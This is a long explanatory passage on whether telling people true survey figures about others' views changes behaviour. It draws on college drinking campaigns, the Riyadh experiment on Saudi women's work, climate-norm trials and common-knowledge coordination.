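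Small-group sessions need trained leaders and an hour of every student's time. From the mid-1990s, many colleges adopted a cheaper method called *social norms marketing*. A college surveys its students about their drinking, then uses posters and fliers to advertise how much most of them drink. Students are supposed to lower their estimates of how much others drink, feel less pressure to keep up, and drink less. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Study: Campaign fails to curb college drinking* (2003) describes a sample poster telling students that most people at their college had no more than five drinks at a party. By then, alcohol manufacturers and government agencies had spent $8 million on such campaigns.

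A slogan like this describes how much students drink, not how much they approve of drinking. A student could believe it and still think her friends would be disappointed if she didn't drink alcohol. If a campaign using it failed, that would therefore be little evidence against the idea that pluralistic ignorance keeps students drinking. The slogan also sets a lenient standard. Schroeder and Prentice define binge drinking as five or more drinks in a row, so the majority it describes could include students who binge. A student who usually has two drinks might take it as permission to have more, much as some households that used little energy began using more after learning the local average.

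*Personalised normative feedback* is given to individuals, often heavy drinkers, by post, online or in a meeting. *Cognitive-Affective Change Mechanisms in Personalized Normative Feedback* explains that it gives a heavy drinker two comparisons. If a student has 12 drinks a week and thinks typical students have 10, when they actually have five, the feedback tells him that others drink less than he does and less than he thought. If he then cuts down, either comparison could be the reason. He might be embarrassed to find himself far above average even if he had been right about what the average was.

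### What the trials found

Perkins, who developed the social norms approach, wrote in 2002 that several pilot studies and campus experiments had shown a substantial benefit. But in a national evaluation, *Perception and reality*, Wechsler, Nelson and colleagues (2003) used surveys from 1997, 1999 and 2001 to compare drinking at 37 colleges that ran campaigns with drinking at colleges that did not, and found no decline at the colleges with campaigns. Henry Wechsler, who directed the study at Harvard, told reporters that social norms marketing was "a feel good program".

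Hobart and William Smith Colleges (2003), where Perkins taught, published his reply within days. He called the evaluation seriously flawed and complained that it ignored controlled experiments with better results. The evaluation is limited because colleges chose for themselves whether to run a campaign. A college with a worsening alcohol problem has more reason to start one, which could hide a real benefit.

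William DeJong and colleagues dealt with this problem by randomly assigning 18 colleges either to run a campaign or to go without one. They surveyed students before the campaigns began and three years later, and reported in *A Multisite Randomized Trial of Social Norms Marketing Campaigns* (2006) that students at the campaign colleges had a lower relative risk of alcohol consumption. Colleges that campaigned more intensively also seemed to get better results. The trial was the most rigorous test of the method up to then.

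DeJong and colleagues repeated the trial at 14 other colleges and published the results in 2009. This time, students at the campaign colleges neither drank less than students elsewhere nor thought that their peers drank less. Because the campaigns did not change students' beliefs, the trial provides little evidence about what would happen if those beliefs did change. DeJong and colleagues suggested that campaigns might work less well where many shops and bars near a campus sell alcohol, but they thought this needed more research.

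The largest summary of the evidence is *Social norms interventions are not effective enough on their own* (2015), from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health research. It covers 70 trials with 44,958 students, including trials of personal feedback, group sessions and campaigns. The reviewers focused on results at least four months after the students received the information.

Across 32 trials that measured how much students drank, those who received information about norms had 0.9 fewer drinks a week (uncertainty range roughly 0.5 to 1.4), a reduction of about 7 per cent from a baseline of 13.7. The baseline is high partly because many of the trials recruited heavier drinkers. Relative to the usual variation between students, the effect is about a quarter the size of the one Schroeder and Prentice found.

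The format made no clear difference to how much students drank, but it did seem to affect how often. Students who got individual feedback face to face drank on 0.32 fewer days a week, from a starting point of 2.74, and those who got it online drank on 0.17 fewer. Group feedback and marketing campaigns had no detectable effect on frequency. The group result is discouraging for anyone hoping to repeat the Princeton experiment elsewhere, although that experiment measured only how much students drank.

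Cochrane's reviewers concluded that effects this small were of no practical use, and warned that weaknesses in the trials might have exaggerated them. Their conclusion about practical use is debatable, since even Wechsler accepted that campaigns were cheap, and one drink fewer per student is a large total reduction on a large campus. But the evidence for spending even a little money on campaigns is weak, because one of the two large randomised trials of them found no effect.

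### What defenders of the campaigns say

Supporters of social norms marketing object that Cochrane's review contains little evidence about it. *New Meta-Analysis of Social Norms Interventions* (2015), a post on a website about the approach, points out that an edition from early that year included only three marketing studies. This is a fair reason to be less confident in rejecting the campaigns, but it is not evidence that they work, and it does not change the small effects found for personal feedback.

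Defenders can also argue that campaigns failed because students saw too little of them, since a few posters in a corridor are unlikely to counteract a weekend of parties. DeJong's first trial supports this argument, because more intensive campaigns had better results. But DeJong and colleagues randomised which colleges ran a campaign, not how intensively they ran it, so the colleges that campaigned harder may have been better organised in other ways that reduced drinking.

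Or students may have seen the posters but not believed them. A student who recently saw someone passed out from drinking has some reason to doubt a reassuring statistic, particularly if a brewer helped pay for the posters. Either weak exposure or disbelief would explain why students' estimates did not change in the second trial. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to ask students whether they remembered the message and, if so, whether they believed it.

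The posters may also have described the wrong reference group. A student who wants to keep the respect of six friends may not care what most of the campus does. Kenney's finding fits this explanation, but it also poses a problem for the campaigns. If students already know how much their friends drink, posters do not need to correct that belief. They could still correct students' beliefs about whether their friends approve of drinking, but these slogans do not mention approval.

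### Which way the influence runs

The case for campaigns depends heavily on evidence that students who think others drink a lot tend to drink a lot themselves. Perkins, Haines and Rice surveyed 76,145 students at 130 colleges for *Misperceiving the College Drinking Norm and Related Problems* (2005). Students' beliefs about drinking on their campus predicted their own drinking better than anything else the researchers measured.

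This pattern would appear if the belief caused the drinking, but also if the drinking caused the belief. Heavy drinkers spend their evenings with other heavy drinkers and may take them as typical, and they may also like to think that their own habits are normal. At a hypothetical college, 80 of every 100 students have three drinks a week and the other 20 have 15, for an average of 5.4. Other students have no influence on how much anyone drinks. Each student guesses the campus average by taking the midpoint between her own drinking and eight drinks, a figure everyone has picked up from the noise of parties.

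| | Own drinks a week | Guess at the campus average |
|---|---|---|
| 80 light drinkers | 3 | 5.5 |
| 20 heavy drinkers | 15 | 11.5 |
| All 100 students | 5.4 | 6.7 |

A survey of this college would find that students overestimate drinking, and that those who overestimate it most drink the most. Both findings would be true, but telling everyone the real average would not change how much anyone drinks. The assumption that people's guesses lean towards their own position is also plausible. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* cites Prentice and Miller's drinking research as a case in which false consensus and pluralistic ignorance occurred together.

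Comparisons between colleges have the same weakness. *Studies Find Social Norms Strategy Reduces Drinking at Colleges*, a 2004 news article, reports on research at 130 colleges. The researchers concluded that inflated perceptions had made drinking problems worse at about a quarter of the colleges. But students at a college with worse drinking problems would see more drunkenness, and that alone could inflate their perceptions.

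Following people over time helps a little in showing whether perceived norms influence attitudes. In Prentice and Miller's third study, men estimated the norm before their attitudes changed, which is consistent with influence. But other events between September and December could also have changed these second-year students' attitudes, and the Princeton first-years later moved the opposite way.

Randomised trials give the best evidence on whether students' beliefs about others' drinking affect their own, because chance decides who is told the true average. They suggest that these beliefs have an effect, but a small one. Suppose that students who put the campus average one drink higher also have half a drink more themselves, entirely because of that belief. Heavy drinkers who learn that the average is five drinks lower than they thought, and fully accept it, should then have 2.5 fewer drinks.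 If they have only 0.9 fewer, either the belief accounts for about a third of the correlation, or they only partly accepted the new figure. Trials can separate these explanations only if they report changes in students' estimates as well as in their drinking.

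## Saudi men and women's work outside the home

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) examined whether Saudi husbands kept their wives from working outside the home partly because they overestimated how many other men would disapprove. The economists corrected men's beliefs about what other men approved of, then measured what the men did. Most college campaigns, by contrast, told students how much others drank, not what others approved of.

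In 2017, less than 15 per cent of Saudi women aged 15 and over had a job. Under the custom of male guardianship, a husband usually had the final say on whether his wife worked. The law required a guardian's permission until 2011, and many employers still asked for it afterwards. Other people can easily see when a woman works outside the home, so a husband who expected them to disapprove had a reason to say no even if he didn't object himself.

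### The experiment in Riyadh

In October 2017, a survey company brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in 17 sessions of about 30. All of them had smartphones and at least some college education. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29, so they were guessing about something close to a real reference group.

The men read the statement "In my opinion, women should be allowed to work outside of the home" among others about the minimum wage and unemployment insurance. They said whether they agreed and guessed how many of the other 29 men did. The man with the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The men answered on their phones, and the company turned every other chair round so that nobody could read his neighbour's screen. The company had a list of names but never saw the answers, and the researchers saw the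 answers with only the last three digits of each man's phone number.

Overall, 87 per cent of the men agreed, but on average they guessed that only 63 per cent did, which was 24 points too low. Seventy-two per cent underestimated support in their own session.

A random half of the men then saw a chart showing how many people in their session had agreed. Finally, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service, which would email her weekly lists of jobs outside the home. Of the men who had seen the chart, 32.0 per cent signed their wives up, compared with 23.5 per cent of those who had not.

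Sign-ups rose only among men who had not overestimated support. Among the 374 who had guessed the true figure or less, the sign-up rate was 21.4 per cent without the chart and 33.5 per cent with it. Among the 126 who had guessed too high, it was 30.9 per cent without the chart and 28.2 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. We would expect this pattern if correcting men's beliefs caused the increase, because the chart showed more support than expected only to men who had guessed too low. But the difference between the two groups' responses is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.115), so the experiment does not establish that the chart affected only men who had guessed too low.

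The median guess was 67 per cent, so the typical man in these sessions knew that most of the others agreed with him and only underestimated how many. In the best-known kind of pluralistic ignorance, people in the majority think they are in the minority. Some of the underestimate may be hedging, because the half-and-half formula used earlier turns 87 per cent into 68.5, which is close to the median guess.

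A man who thinks that 63 per cent of his neighbours approve may still expect disapproval from the other 37 per cent, when only 13 per cent disagree. That difference can be enough to change his decision, as it can for the employee who wants to leave on time.

### Three to five months later

The company telephoned the men between January and March 2018 and got usable answers from 381 of them. The table shows the main results in per cent, with differences and margins of error in percentage points.

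| | Did not see the chart | Saw the chart | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5 | 32.0 | 8.5 | ± 8 |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8 | 16.2 | 10.4 | ± 6 |
| Wife had since interviewed for one | 1.1 | 5.8 | 4.7 | ± 4 |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4 | 9.4 | 2.1 | ± 6 |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3 | 76.4 | 11.2 | ± 9 |
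| Average guess at neighbours' support | 43.9 | 56.6 | 12.7 | ± 5 |

Some of these percentages are based on small numbers of women. Thirty-one wives of men who had seen the chart had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 11 in the other group. Eleven had been to an interview, compared with two, and 18 worked outside the home, compared with 14. The difference in employment could easily be due to chance, and the data are consistent with anything from a small fall to a rise of nearly 8 percentage points.

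The men who had seen the chart still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support for women's work than the other men did. But they guessed 57 per cent on average, while the figures on the charts had averaged 87 per cent. They may have forgotten some of what they saw, or decided that the men at the hotel were more liberal than their neighbours. The second belief would be reasonable, because the researchers had recruited only young men who had been to college.

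Twenty-four per cent of the original participants are missing from these later results. Some did not answer the phone, and the researchers left out a few who had the same last three digits as another man in their session. This is probably not a serious problem, because the two groups lost similar numbers (57 and 62 men) and those who dropped out resembled those who stayed. When the researchers allowed for the possibility that the chart had affected who stayed, they put the effect on applications between 10 and 12 points.

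A larger worry is that all the later results come from husbands' reports by phone. A man who has learned that his neighbours approve of women's work may be more willing to say that his wife applied for a job, whether or not she did. This would make the chart look more effective than it was. The sign-ups are better evidence, because each man gave up $5 and had to supply his wife's contact details, but they show only that he was willing to let her receive job listings.

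The job listings may explain some of the applications. More of the men who saw the chart signed up, so more of their wives received the listings in weekly emails. Bursztyn and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate the effect of the emails from a lasting change in what the men believed about others. The answers about driving lessons suggest that the emails are not the whole explanation, but that question was hypothetical.

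The follow-up also suggests that for many couples, the original choice was about where the wife would work rather than whether she would work. At the hotel, 65 per cent of the men had said that their wives were employed, which surprised the researchers. On the phone, the researchers learned that only about 8 per cent of the wives had been working outside the home at the time. Most of the other employed wives worked from home, apparently often in telephone customer service or data entry.

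### How widespread the mistake is

In an anonymous online survey in February and March 2018, the researchers asked about 1,500 married men aged 18 to 35 across the country whether they agreed with the same statement. Eighty-two per cent agreed, and 92 per cent underestimated how many others did. The average guess was about 25 percentage points too low.

Men might have exaggerated their support to please the researchers, so a random half of them took part in a list experiment, which put support at 80 per cent. The men might also have guessed low because they expected others to hide their support, so the researchers asked some of them to guess what others had answered and the rest to guess what others really thought. The two sets of guesses were almost the same.

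This support dated back to at least 2010–2011, when 77 per cent of about 700 Saudi men in the Arab Barometer, a regional opinion survey, agreed that a married woman could work outside the home if she wished. Among men over 35 the figure was 74 per cent, so support was not limited to young men like those in the later surveys. If Saudi men underestimated support because their impressions were out of date, those impressions were at least seven years old by 2018.

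In early 2020, the researchers surveyed another 703 married men, this time aged 18 to 45, and asked how often their male friends and relatives discussed whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Eighty-four per cent of the men supported allowing it.

| How often friends and relatives discuss it | Share of men | Average guess at support |
|---|---|---|
| Very often | 16% | 80% |
| Often | 10% | 76% |
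| Sometimes | 15% | 66% |
| Rarely | 21% | 41% |
| Very rarely | 38% | 44% |

Men who very often heard women's work outside the home discussed were nearly right about how many other men supported it. The 59 per cent who rarely or very rarely heard it discussed typically thought that most men opposed it. This is the best-known kind of pluralistic ignorance, in which people mistake a majority view for a minority one. It can't be explained by unsure respondents hedging their guesses towards 50 per cent.

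Men who never hear women's work outside the home discussed have to guess what others think, so silence might cause the mistake. The mistake might also cause the silence, because a man who thinks his friends are conservative has a reason not to bring the subject up. Each could reinforce the other, which would help explain how an error survives for years among people who see each other every week. To find out whether conversation corrects the mistake, researchers would have to prompt some randomly chosen groups of friends to discuss the subject.

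### Telling women instead of men

In early 2020, Bursztyn and colleagues also tested the same idea on women looking for work. A Saudi survey company phoned 291 women in Riyadh, Jeddah and Dammam who had already said they were interested in a one-day job interviewing people by telephone from home for 200 riyals. The company offered them a choice between that job and conducting the same survey in person in shopping malls for 240 riyals plus transport.

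Before describing the jobs, the caller told every woman that the company supported Vision 2030, the government's economic reform plan, which encourages women to work. A random half also heard that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. Among the women who heard this, 33 per cent chose the mall job and 27 per cent turned up for it, compared with 18 per cent and 15 per cent of the other women.

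This is the best evidence that the information changed what people did, because the employer's records show who came to work. It also adds to the first experiment, which could not show that more women had taken jobs. But the job lasted a day, and these women had already volunteered for survey work.

The reason the information worked is less clear. Nobody had asked the women what they thought men believed, so some may not have been underestimating men's support. A woman could also have taken the extra passage as a hint that the company wanted to hire people for the malls. Or she could have used the figure to persuade a reluctant husband, in which case his beliefs may have mattered more than hers.

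### Persuasion and other explanations

A man who sees a chart showing that 87 per cent of his neighbours support women's work may change his own opinion as well as his belief about theirs, if he reasons that so many people are unlikely to be wrong. This would be persuasion rather than norm correction. Bursztyn and colleagues cannot rule it out because they did not ask the men for their own opinions again after showing them the chart.

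Persuading opponents can't explain most of the effect. Only 65 of the 500 men opposed women's work at the start, and the estimated effect was just as large without them. Among those 65, sign-ups were about 11 percentage points higher for men who had seen the chart, but the group is too small to rule out chance. The chart could have strengthened support among the other 435, but this would not have shown up in their answers because they could only agree or disagree with the statement.

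The men might also have inferred from the wide support for women's work that many firms were willing to hire women. The researchers checked this by asking what share of private firms had separate sections for men and women, which the law then required of firms that employed both. Men who had seen the chart gave only slightly higher estimates, so this explanation seems unlikely.

A better test of persuasion would offer some wives jobs outside the home and others equally good jobs that no neighbour would notice. If the chart persuades men that women's work is a good thing, it should increase interest in both kinds of job. If it mainly reduces fear of disapproval, it should increase interest in the visible jobs much more. The recruitment experiment is close to this test, but it offered both jobs to the same women, so it shows only that the information made the visible job more attractive relative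 to the other.

### Allowing it and wanting it

A man can think that women should be allowed to work outside the home and still not want his own wife to do so. In Riyadh, 87 per cent of the men agreed with the statement, but 68 per cent of those who saw the chart still chose the $5. Some of their wives may have been content with the work they had at home or not have wanted a job, so the choice doesn't show how many husbands objected. But correcting the mistake left most of the men's decisions unchanged.

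*A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023) surveyed 477 male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh three times in 2020, asking about the family as well as work. As in the earlier research, the students overwhelmingly agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home but underestimated how many others agreed.

The students' views on working mothers were very different. Eighty-six per cent of the men and 77 per cent of the women agreed that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job, and 76 per cent of the men and 65 per cent of the women thought that a preschool child is likely to suffer if the mother works. The students did not overestimate how common these views were. When their guesses were far off, they mostly thought other students were more relaxed about working mothers than they really were.

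These two results fit together if people think that women in general have a right to work but that mothers of small children would do better to stay at home. Correcting mistaken beliefs about support for women's work would then do little for these mothers, because most people really object to their working and find that norm worthwhile despite its drawbacks.

In the last survey, Alkhuzam and colleagues showed half of the students how many others supported women's work. This did not change the students' own opinions, how likely they thought they were to have a job at 25 or 30, or what they would pay for help with a CV. These results are weak evidence against the Riyadh finding. The main comparison combines men and women, and a man's plans for his own career have no obvious reason to depend on whether people approve of women working. The students already put their chance of working at 25 at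 about 82 per cent, which left little room for a rise. Only 5 per cent were married, so few faced the decision that the Riyadh husbands had faced.

The information did change one belief. Students who did not see it guessed that 71 per cent of male students thought a preschool child suffers when the mother works, while those who saw it guessed 79 per cent. The increase came from male students' guesses. Alkhuzam and colleagues call it a negative spillover and suggest that these students may prefer to believe that women will not compete with them for jobs. The guesses became more pessimistic but no less accurate. The true figure in the first survey was 76 per cent, so they went from about 5 points too low to 3 points too high.

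An earlier experiment at the same university was more encouraging. Aloud, Al-Rashood and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 female students in 2018 (*Information and Social Norms*, 2020). Students who were told nothing about their peers' plans put their own chance of working at age 25 at 68 per cent on average, but guessed that only 52 per cent of other female students expected to be working by then. Those who were told became more confident that they would work themselves, especially if they had greatly underestimated how many of their peers planned to work.

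The message in that experiment also included graduates' average wages and details of a government scheme for jobseekers, so the students may have been responding to any of the three. Its figure for other students' plans was probably too high as well. It said their peers put their own chance of working at 80 per cent, based on a survey of about 80 students who had attended focus groups. In the much larger survey, the figure was 68 per cent. Some of the effect may therefore have come from replacing an underestimate with an overestimate.

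In another part of the experiment, the researchers also asked students whether they would like to share their answers with their parents, expecting that thinking about the older generation would weaken the effect. The effect did not weaken, and in many respects it was larger. But these students became more likely to expect a career in education, where men and women often work apart.

The type of workplace also matters in neighbouring Qatar. Blaydes, Gengler and Lari (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Constraints to Female Labor Force Participation*, chose Qatar because the usual economic obstacles to women's work are small there. Almost any citizen who wants a government job can get one, and most families can afford a nanny. Yet only 37 per cent of Qatari women were in the labour force, compared with 67 per cent of men. Qataris generally supported women's work, but their support fell when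 they considered actual jobs for their own female relatives, especially jobs where men and women would work together.

The vast majority of Qataris said they were not worried that others would think badly of a working woman or her family, and most believed their friends and fellow citizens agreed. Blaydes and colleagues propose that conservative societies go through two stages as women enter a new part of public life. At first, families worry about what other people will think. Once everyone knows society accepts the change, they worry about how to manage at home. Correcting beliefs about what others think would help only in the first stage.

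This is a reasonable way to reconcile the Qatari and Saudi findings, but it relies on people's own accounts of what worries them. People may be reluctant to admit that they care what the neighbours think, or may not notice that they do. Those who believe that others share their views may also be mistaken.

### Where most people really do object

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* reuses the Riyadh data to illustrate a method for deciding who should receive a treatment, but reanalyzing the same data can't show whether a new group of men would respond the same way.

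The 8.5-point rise in sign-ups reported in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) is therefore the original result, not a second confirmation. Surveys in other countries can at least show whether people there also misjudge what others think.

The Persistent's *The Power of Imagined Social Norms* describes a survey of more than 4,000 households in Pakistan in which both men and women tended to underestimate support for women working outside the home. The 60-country gender study found the same error in every country it covered.

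The findings from rural Bangladesh are different. For *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?*, Iversen, Barooah and colleagues interviewed men and women from 903 households in the north-west of the country. They asked each woman whether it was all right for her to work outside the home, and each man whether it was all right for his wife, rather than asking about women in general. Only 45 per cent of the women and 41 per cent of the men approved.

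Approval depended heavily on the kind of work. More than 90 per cent of both men and women approved of the wife earning money at home. But 32 per cent of women and 27 per cent of men approved of her running a business elsewhere, and about a fifth approved of her selling fish in the local market. Iversen and colleagues suggest that people may worry about a woman working alone, or look down on selling fish. A garment factory, where she would work alongside other women, may seem safer and more respectable.

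Iversen and colleagues also report that villagers overestimated support for women working outside the home. For example, 63 per cent of women predicted that other women in the village would approve, but only 45 per cent did. The researchers conclude that correcting beliefs would do little good in these villages, since learning the true level of support would be discouraging.

But the two figures measure different things. Participants predicted the most common of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", not how many people approved. Suppose in a village of 100 women, 5 strongly agree, 40 agree, 15 are neutral, 25 disagree and 15 strongly disagree. Only 45 approve, but "agree" is the most common answer, so a woman who predicted it would be right. The villagers may therefore have been more accurate than the comparison suggests. The conclusion about policy still holds, because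 telling people that fewer than half of their neighbours approve is unlikely to encourage anyone.

Attitudes in the region can also change quickly, and not always towards more freedom for women. Iversen and colleagues found in a separate survey of about 3,500 households that support for women working full time in fish farming fell between 2021 and 2023, by more than 10 points among women and by 5 to 10 points among men. Support for women owning fish ponds rose over the same period. Survey figures used to correct people's beliefs could therefore become misleading within a few years.

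### Saudi women's employment since the experiment

Saudi women's employment has roughly doubled since 2017. According to GASTAT, the Saudi statistics authority, 31.3 per cent of Saudi women had a job in the third quarter of 2024 and 29.7 per cent a year later. The business news site Zawya reports a rate of 31 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, 4.2 percentage points higher than five years earlier. If these figures are comparable with those for 2017, most of the increase came before the end of 2020. The figures do not show how many of the women work outside the home.

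The experiments did not cause women's growing participation in the workforce. They gave the true figures to only 253 men and 147 women, and the government was making many changes at the time. It let women drive from 2018. In 2019 it allowed women over 21 to get a passport and travel abroad without a guardian's permission, and banned sex discrimination in employment. Alkhuzam and colleagues also mention looser rules on segregation and rapid growth in university enrolment. Aloud and colleagues cite research showing that quotas for hiring Saudi citizens led private firms to employ more women, including firms that the quotas did not force to change. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Women Help Steady Unemployment at End of 2025* (2026) credits the reforms linked to Vision 2030 for women's growing participation.

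Men's beliefs about one another do not seem to have driven the early part of the increase either. The share of Saudi women working or looking for work rose from 17.4 per cent in 2017 to 23.2 per cent in 2019. In early 2018, married men aged 18 to 35 guessed that about 57 per cent of their peers supported women working outside the home. In early 2020 they guessed 54 per cent, while actual support stayed just above 80 per cent. The two surveys drew on different samples, so the small fall may not reflect a real change, but there is no sign that men were underestimating support any less.

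## What happens when people are told the real numbers

Correcting people's beliefs about what others think changed some men's behavior within minutes in Riyadh, while many campus drinking campaigns had little or no effect. Results vary so much partly because a survey figure can weaken a custom only after several steps, and any of them can fail. The table shows these steps for an employee in the office of 100 who dislikes staying late but thinks 66 of her colleagues approve of it. The company then publishes a survey in which only 30 approve.

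| Step | If it succeeds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| She believes the figure | She accepts that 30 people approve | She suspects that the company invented it or that people lied |
| Her belief about others moves | Her own estimate falls from 66 to about 30 | She thinks that her team is different, or soon forgets |
| She expects less disapproval | She expects few people to mind if she leaves on time | She expects criticism from people who only pretend to like the custom |
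| She acts differently | She goes home at half past five | She has too much work, or needs others to leave first |
| Others notice | Her empty desk makes the custom look weaker | She works where nobody can see her desk |

If four in five people complete each of the first four steps, only about two in five complete all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41). The last step determines whether the effect spreads beyond the people who saw the survey.

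In DeJong's second trial of campus campaigns, students' estimates didn't change, so the message failed at or before the second step. The Riyadh husbands got further, but months later their estimates were well below the figures they had seen.

### Climate messages in 11 countries

Some of the largest tests of norm correction concern climate change. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,653 adults online in 11 countries for *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*. Participants said whether human activity was mainly, partly or not at all responsible for climate change. They could also answer that the climate was not changing or that they didn't know. They then estimated what percentage of people in their country would give each answer. The true percentages came from a 2020 YouGov survey.

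Participants underestimated how many people thought humans were at least partly responsible for climate change. In all 11 countries, they overestimated the share who thought the climate was not changing, by between 6 percentage points in China and 11 in Mexico. Only 2 per cent of Mexicans held this view, but the average guess was about 13 per cent.

An error of 11 points could matter to someone deciding whether to bring up the subject. Among ten randomly chosen Mexicans, the chance that at least one denies climate change is about 18 per cent. It would be 75 per cent if 13 per cent of Mexicans denied it.

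Hedging probably explains some of the overestimate. A participant with no idea how opinion divides might give each of the five answers 20 per cent, which would inflate the estimate for every small group. But that can't explain the guesses in China, where 23 per cent of people thought humans were mainly responsible and participants guessed about 40 per cent.

All participants then saw their own estimate of how many people thought humans were at least partly responsible. A random half also saw the true figure, which ranged from 71 per cent in Indonesia to 88 per cent in Brazil. The researchers compared the two groups, including only participants who held that view themselves.

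People who saw the true figure were slightly more willing to tell strangers what they thought about climate change. The difference was a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the data are also consistent with no effect. Seeing the figure did not make people more willing to change how they lived, more likely to want the government to make climate change a priority, or more confident that their fellow citizens could prevent the damage together. For each of these three outcomes, the data favoured no effect over an effect by more than 200 to 1.

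To check whether participants had disbelieved the figure, Geiger and colleagues ran a follow-up with 219 people in Brazil. Among those who accepted human responsibility, the average estimate of how many Brazilians agreed was 73 per cent after seeing the true figure and 64 per cent without it. The message therefore raised people's estimates, but they remained well below the true 88 per cent. If people in the other countries reacted in the same way, the message mostly failed at a step after this change in belief.

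One possible reason is that people can learn that most Brazilians blame humans for climate change and still doubt that those Brazilians would do anything about it. In the main study, seeing the figure added only 1.5 points to estimates of how many others would change their lifestyles, and that increase could be due to chance.

More generally, beliefs only weakly predict behaviour. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, report an average correlation of 0.17, so beliefs account for about 3 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The correlation is higher, at 0.30, for beliefs about the consequences of an action. They argue that a belief affects behaviour most when someone is already deciding what to do and can get from the belief to the decision in few steps of reasoning. The belief that most people here think humans cause climate change is many steps away from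 a decision to eat less meat.

Willingness to speak up, the only outcome that may have improved, is the one that depends most directly on what other people think. A person may refuse to change how she lives because of the expense or inconvenience, and learning that others share her views removes neither. This explanation fits the results, but the effect is so close to zero that it supports the explanation only weakly.

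Earlier experiments may have made climate messages look more effective than they are. Geiger and colleagues point out that many of those experiments used invented figures, which could be more surprising than the real ones.

### Three messages in 42 countries

Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, compared three kinds of message using data on 16,089 people from a larger international trial. The trial randomly assigned participants to read one of the messages or a passage from *Great Expectations*.

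The "pluralistic ignorance" message was a norm correction in which participants guessed how many people in their country considered climate change a global emergency, then saw the measured figure (or a regional one where no national figure existed). The "dynamic norm" message described how concern about the climate was growing. The "work together" message was a flyer stating that most people were trying to reduce their carbon footprints and inviting the reader to join in.

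Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. They could also do up to eight pages of a tedious number-sorting task, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page done properly. The table shows how each group compared with the group that had read Dickens. An asterisk marks a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

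| Message | Belief in climate change | Support for policies | Willing to share the post | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | +0.9 | +0.6 | +2 points | −0.12 |
| Dynamic norm | +1.1 | +1.3* | +7 points* | −0.08 |
| Work together | −0.1 | +0.2 | +5 points* | −0.37* |

The norm correction had no clear effect on any outcome. The other two messages made people more willing to share the post, but none of the three increased the amount of work people did for the climate. The "work together" message reduced tree planting by about 9 per cent. Perhaps people who had just read that most others were already making an effort felt less need to make one themselves, but the trial did not test this.

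Acierno and colleagues had expected all three messages to work better in tight cultures, where people pay more attention to norms. The norm correction instead worked better in loose cultures, where it raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points and support for policies by 1.9. In tight cultures it changed neither and slightly reduced tree planting. This is what we might expect if Gavrilets and colleagues are right to recommend accurate polls for loose cultures. But the differences between tight and loose cultures were small, and no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons they had made.

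### Telling each person and telling everyone

The participants in these trials read the figures alone. For some decisions, it matters whether other people have seen the figure too.

Suppose that Anna and Ben are the only people in a small office. Both dislike staying late, and each thinks that the other likes it. Staying is worth 0 to each of them. Leaving on time is worth 1 if they both do it, but it costs 2 to be the only one who leaves. If *p* is the chance that Ben will leave, then Anna can expect

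*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2 = 3*p* − 2

from leaving, so she should go only if she thinks that *p* is more than two-thirds.

A consultant now tells each of them, in private, that the other dislikes the custom. Anna doesn't know that the consultant has also spoken to Ben, so she assumes he still thinks she likes staying late. She expects him to stay so that he isn't the only one to leave, and she stays for the same reason. Ben reasons the same way, so the custom survives even though each of them now knows what the other wants.

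If the consultant tells them both in the same room, what they want becomes common knowledge, and neither has this reason to hold back. It is then reasonable for them to leave together, but they could still both stay. If each expects the other to stay out of habit, each is still better off staying.

Telling people the real numbers in private can be enough to change what they do when they can act alone. The husbands in Riyadh, for example, could sign their wives up for the job service without waiting for other men to do the same.

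*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* reports an experiment much like the example of Anna and Ben. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger profit, which they would get only if the partner also chose to work together. More of them tried to work together when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger had told both or each had found out separately.

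In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?*, the political scientist Michael Chwe describes Eric Arias's field study of how a radio soap opera affected attitudes to violence against women in Mexico. People who listened to it on CD at home did not change their attitudes significantly. Those who heard it over a village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, and so knew that others were hearing it too, became more opposed to such violence and more supportive of gender equality.

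Chwe takes this as evidence that the programme worked only when it was common knowledge. That reading is natural, but people who hear a programme together may also discuss it afterwards, and the study relied partly on a natural experiment rather than random assignment. The public broadcasts also made people more pessimistic about whether violence would decline, which Arias had not expected. Listeners heard a story rather than a survey figure, so the study is only indirect evidence about norm correction.

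Lin (2026), in *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure*, gives another reason why publishing a number might have more effect than showing it to people privately. In Lin's model, people are unsure what is appropriate. Each person combines a starting view that everyone shares with a private impression, and estimates what others think knowing that they have private impressions too. Someone who sees a new number in private revises her own view but knows that the others haven't seen it. If the number is public, she expects them to revise their views as well.

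Suppose for simplicity that the starting view, each person's impression and the published figure are equally reliable guides to what is appropriate. A figure 9 points higher then raises her estimate of what others think by 1.5 points if she alone has seen it, and by 4 points if everyone has. Lin's paper is purely theoretical, and the figures in it come from an earlier group of people. A survey of the office's own staff would tell her more directly what her colleagues think, so whether they have seen it too should matter less.

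### Abandoning a bad norm in the laboratory

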